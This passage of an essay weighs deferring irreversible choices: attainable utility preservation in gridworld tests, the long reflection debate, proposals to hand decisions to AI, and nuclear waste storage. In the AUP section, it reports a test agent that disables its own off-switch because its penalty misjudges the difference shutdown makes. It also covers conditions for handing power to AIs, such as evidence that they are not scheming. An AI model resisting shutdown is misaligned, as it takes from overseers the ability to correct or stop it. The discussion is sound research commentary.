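In one of the test games, the shortest route to a goal pushes a crate into a corner, where it stays stuck permanently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three auxiliary goals are each worth 10 if the agent does nothing. Pushing the crate changes their values to 4, 9 and 8, a total change of 9 out of 30, so the penalty is 0.3. The short route earns 1 before the penalty, and with λ at 0.67 it is worth 1 − 0.67 × 0.3, or 0.80. A detour that earns 0.95 and changes each auxiliary goal by 0.5 is worth 0.92, so the agent takes the detour.

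Nobody has to tell the agent that crates matter. A stuck crate affects many possible goals, so an agent that protects random goals tends to protect the one its designers forgot to specify. As few as five random goals were enough. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Turner explained that the agent was meant to do well even if it was basically unaware of the goal people really wanted it to pursue.

The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, to give the agent a reason not to avoid being switched off. One version disabled its off-switch anyway. It compared disabling the switch now with doing nothing for one step, after which it could still disable the switch. It therefore measured a difference of 1, when the true difference between staying on and being off was 250 at the researchers' discount rate. Another version avoided this mistake by looking nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the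 game. Using this method for nuclear waste would require looking 1,000 years ahead with a simulator that nobody can check.

A more basic limit is that the method protects the agent's options, not people's, because every total in the penalty measures what the agent could still achieve. An AI that ran a waste site could keep all its abilities while people forgot how to run the site. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes an objective based on human power instead. The objective covers a wide variety of goals that people might have, and it is averse to risk and inequality, so making a few people much more powerful would not easily offset a loss of power for many others.

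Attainable utility preservation never penalizes doing nothing, though inaction can also close options. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) gives an example from a simulated world. Someone needs a drink within two steps, and the only water is poisoned. If the agent spends the first step on its own task, it harms no one at that moment, but it won't have time to replace the water and serve it. Balogh scores actions by the least harm that the agent could still guarantee afterwards. On a scale where 1 is harmless, continuing its own task scores 0.2 and replacing the water scores 1. Balogh can calculate these scores exactly because the simulated world has only 27 types of situation and action.

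### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have argued that humanity should defer its largest decisions until after a "long reflection". People would first reduce the risk of extinction and other permanent disasters to a very low level, then take their time to work out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other star systems. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* collects estimates of how long this would take, from centuries to millions of years.

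The order matters because a long wait is dangerous if the risks continue. If the superforecasters' estimate of a 1 per cent chance of extinction by 2100 reflects a constant yearly risk, humanity has a 28 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 years of reflection. For a 90 per cent chance, the yearly risk would have to fall to about 1 in 95,000.

Felix Stocker and Robin Hanson object that reducing the risk this far would itself require large, irreversible choices. People would have to decide on issues such as global government, space settlement and changes to human minds, which are what the reflection is supposed to be about. If so, humanity can't make itself safe before it starts to think about its values.

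In July 2026, Wei Dai raised a different problem in *The Long (Self-)Correction*. Dai thinks the main obstacle is our flaws, rather than the lack of time to think that the name "long reflection" suggests. People are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy and don't realize how bad they are. They care a lot about status, and flattery or a plausible theory can easily mislead them. Dai doubts that even well-behaved AI assistants would fix these flaws, but finds hope in the progress people have somehow made on them over a very long period, which might continue if nobody gains the power to stop it.

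Ord replied that he saw the two ideas as "parts of the same thing", and that Dai had described how people would have to change during a long reflection. He would ideally allow thousands of years for the reflection. He calculated that humanity could wait up to millions of years before losing an appreciable fraction of what the future could contain. He also said that critics such as Hanson attack a proposal nobody made, because the reflection would delay only radical steps such as superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, while work on other technologies could continue.

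This only narrows the objection. Any authority able to prevent every country and company from building superintelligence for thousands of years would be very powerful and might be hard to dismantle. Dai and Ord also still disagree about what should come first. Ord would deal with the urgent dangers and then take time to think. Dai believes that humanity can become secure only once the correction is largely complete, since flawed people could lock in a bad outcome or stop the process too soon.

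Both treat past moral progress as encouraging, but we measure that progress by our own values, and any society will see its history as leading towards what it now believes. The abolition of slavery is strong evidence that people can correct a terrible mistake, but weaker evidence that they will go on correcting mistakes they can't yet see. Developers who adopt deferral should therefore protect the ways people correct each other, such as open criticism and a free choice of leaders, and not simply assume that later people will be wiser.

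### Can AI make the wait shorter?

In 2018 MacAskill imagined 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years. Some researchers now think that superintelligent AI could finish such a debate in weeks or months. In *How long is the long reflection?*, published by the research group Forethought in November 2026, Stefan Torges argues that this view confuses two processes, "learning" and "becoming". AI can enormously speed up learning, which means forming more accurate beliefs. But becoming means changing what one values, and a person needs engagement, experience and practice to do that.

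Suppose an AI simulates Anna's next thousand years and reports that she would end up wanting to fill the world with a certain crystal. Anna today still doesn't want the crystal. To value it, she would have to go through whatever changed her mind. She could tell the AI to act on her future self's values anyway, but she would be giving control to someone she might find completely alien.

This is a serious objection to the delegation chain, in which Anna trusts tomorrow's Anna and, by small steps, ends up with a delegate she might never have chosen directly. Torges adds that a person who defers like this would have to live in the resulting world with their current values. That is a good reason not to let an AI complete the chain in a few months, but it applies much less to the year 3000, when Anna will be dead and the people living with the results will have grown up with their own values.

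Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, would eventually let AI systems make most high-stakes decisions themselves. The essay argues that AIs could be more virtuous than people, more intelligent and better able to keep up with rapid change. They should go on revising their values through moral argument, because fixing today's values in place could make today's moral errors permanent. Before any handover, the AIs would have to meet six conditions:

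- There is strong evidence that they are not scheming.
- They are good at philosophy and want to find the right answer.
- They don't try to lock in their current values.
- Their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons.
- They are intelligent enough for the decisions they will make.
- They have a record of good decisions in lower-stakes work, such as running a company.

The conditions are sensible, but some would be hard to check for decisions about the far future. Success in running a company shows little about a judgment whose result arrives in 1,000 years. The essay suggests surveying philosophers to find out whether AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans, but a survey would again rely on human judgment. If an AI reaches a conclusion that we find abhorrent, we may not be able to tell whether it has found a moral truth or made a mistake.

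A complete handover may also be hard to reverse if, as Bentham's Bulldog expects, it includes control of the legal system. Later people could still hand over power once they had better evidence, and even the delegation chain lets a person choose a machine as their delegate. The case for acting sooner is that some decisions may come too fast for people to make well.

AI developers have so far taken the more cautious side. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks them not to undermine people's ability to correct, retrain or shut down AI systems, and to consider pausing for human confirmation before destructive actions. It also says that giving AIs high-stakes power that could become irrevocable calls for extreme caution, and that Anthropic wants to avoid such decisions for now where possible. OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised in late 2025, tells models not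 to pursue goals of their own, such as avoiding shutdown, and to prefer approaches whose side effects are few or easy to reverse. These rules mostly apply to what a model does during its present work, and neither document specifies how much weight to give deaths in the year 3000.

### Is keeping options open an easier judgment?

The main objection to deferral is that judges still have to decide which options matter. If later people can retrieve fuel for energy, someone can also retrieve it for weapons. Developers have to decide which choices later people would miss, and that depends partly on what today's judges value. They can't just count options, because a country has a vast number of trivial ones, such as what colour to paint the casks.

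Judging what to protect is still easier than ranking whole futures. People with very different values all need health, accurate records and working institutions to pursue those values, so judges can often agree on what to protect. Anna and Ben disagree tenfold about the weight of a death in 1,000 years. But at Anna's discount rate, a death in 25 years has 94 per cent of full weight, so they hardly disagree about the period that matters for Wait. The main results also arrive within a working lifetime, so developers can find out which judges were right.

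The forecasts also matter less if the wait is short. Over 1,000 years of storage, Anna expects 500 deaths and Ben expects 50. Suppose the country instead waits 25 years and then seals the fuel, and that abandoning the casks before then would also cause 1,000 deaths. If the yearly risk is constant, Anna puts the chance of abandonment during the wait at 1.7 per cent and Ben puts it at 0.13 per cent. Anna therefore expects about 17 deaths from the wait, and Ben expects about one. Their estimates differ by 450 deaths for 1,000 years of storage but by only about 16 for the 25-year wait.

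That remaining disagreement can still determine whether to wait. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that by 2050 someone will have found a better way to treat the waste that would save 100 lives. The expected benefit of waiting is then 10 lives, so Ben should wait and Anna should seal the fuel now. To decide whether to defer, we have to estimate what people will learn and what could go wrong in the meantime, but we don't have to predict all the distant consequences that make us clueless.

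Waiting can also become permanent without anyone choosing it. If each generation decides to wait another 25 years, then after 40 generations the country will have followed Store for 1,000 years, with the 50 per cent risk of abandonment that Anna feared. One safeguard is to seal the fuel in 2050 unless people at that time decide otherwise. Today's judges would have to choose that default.
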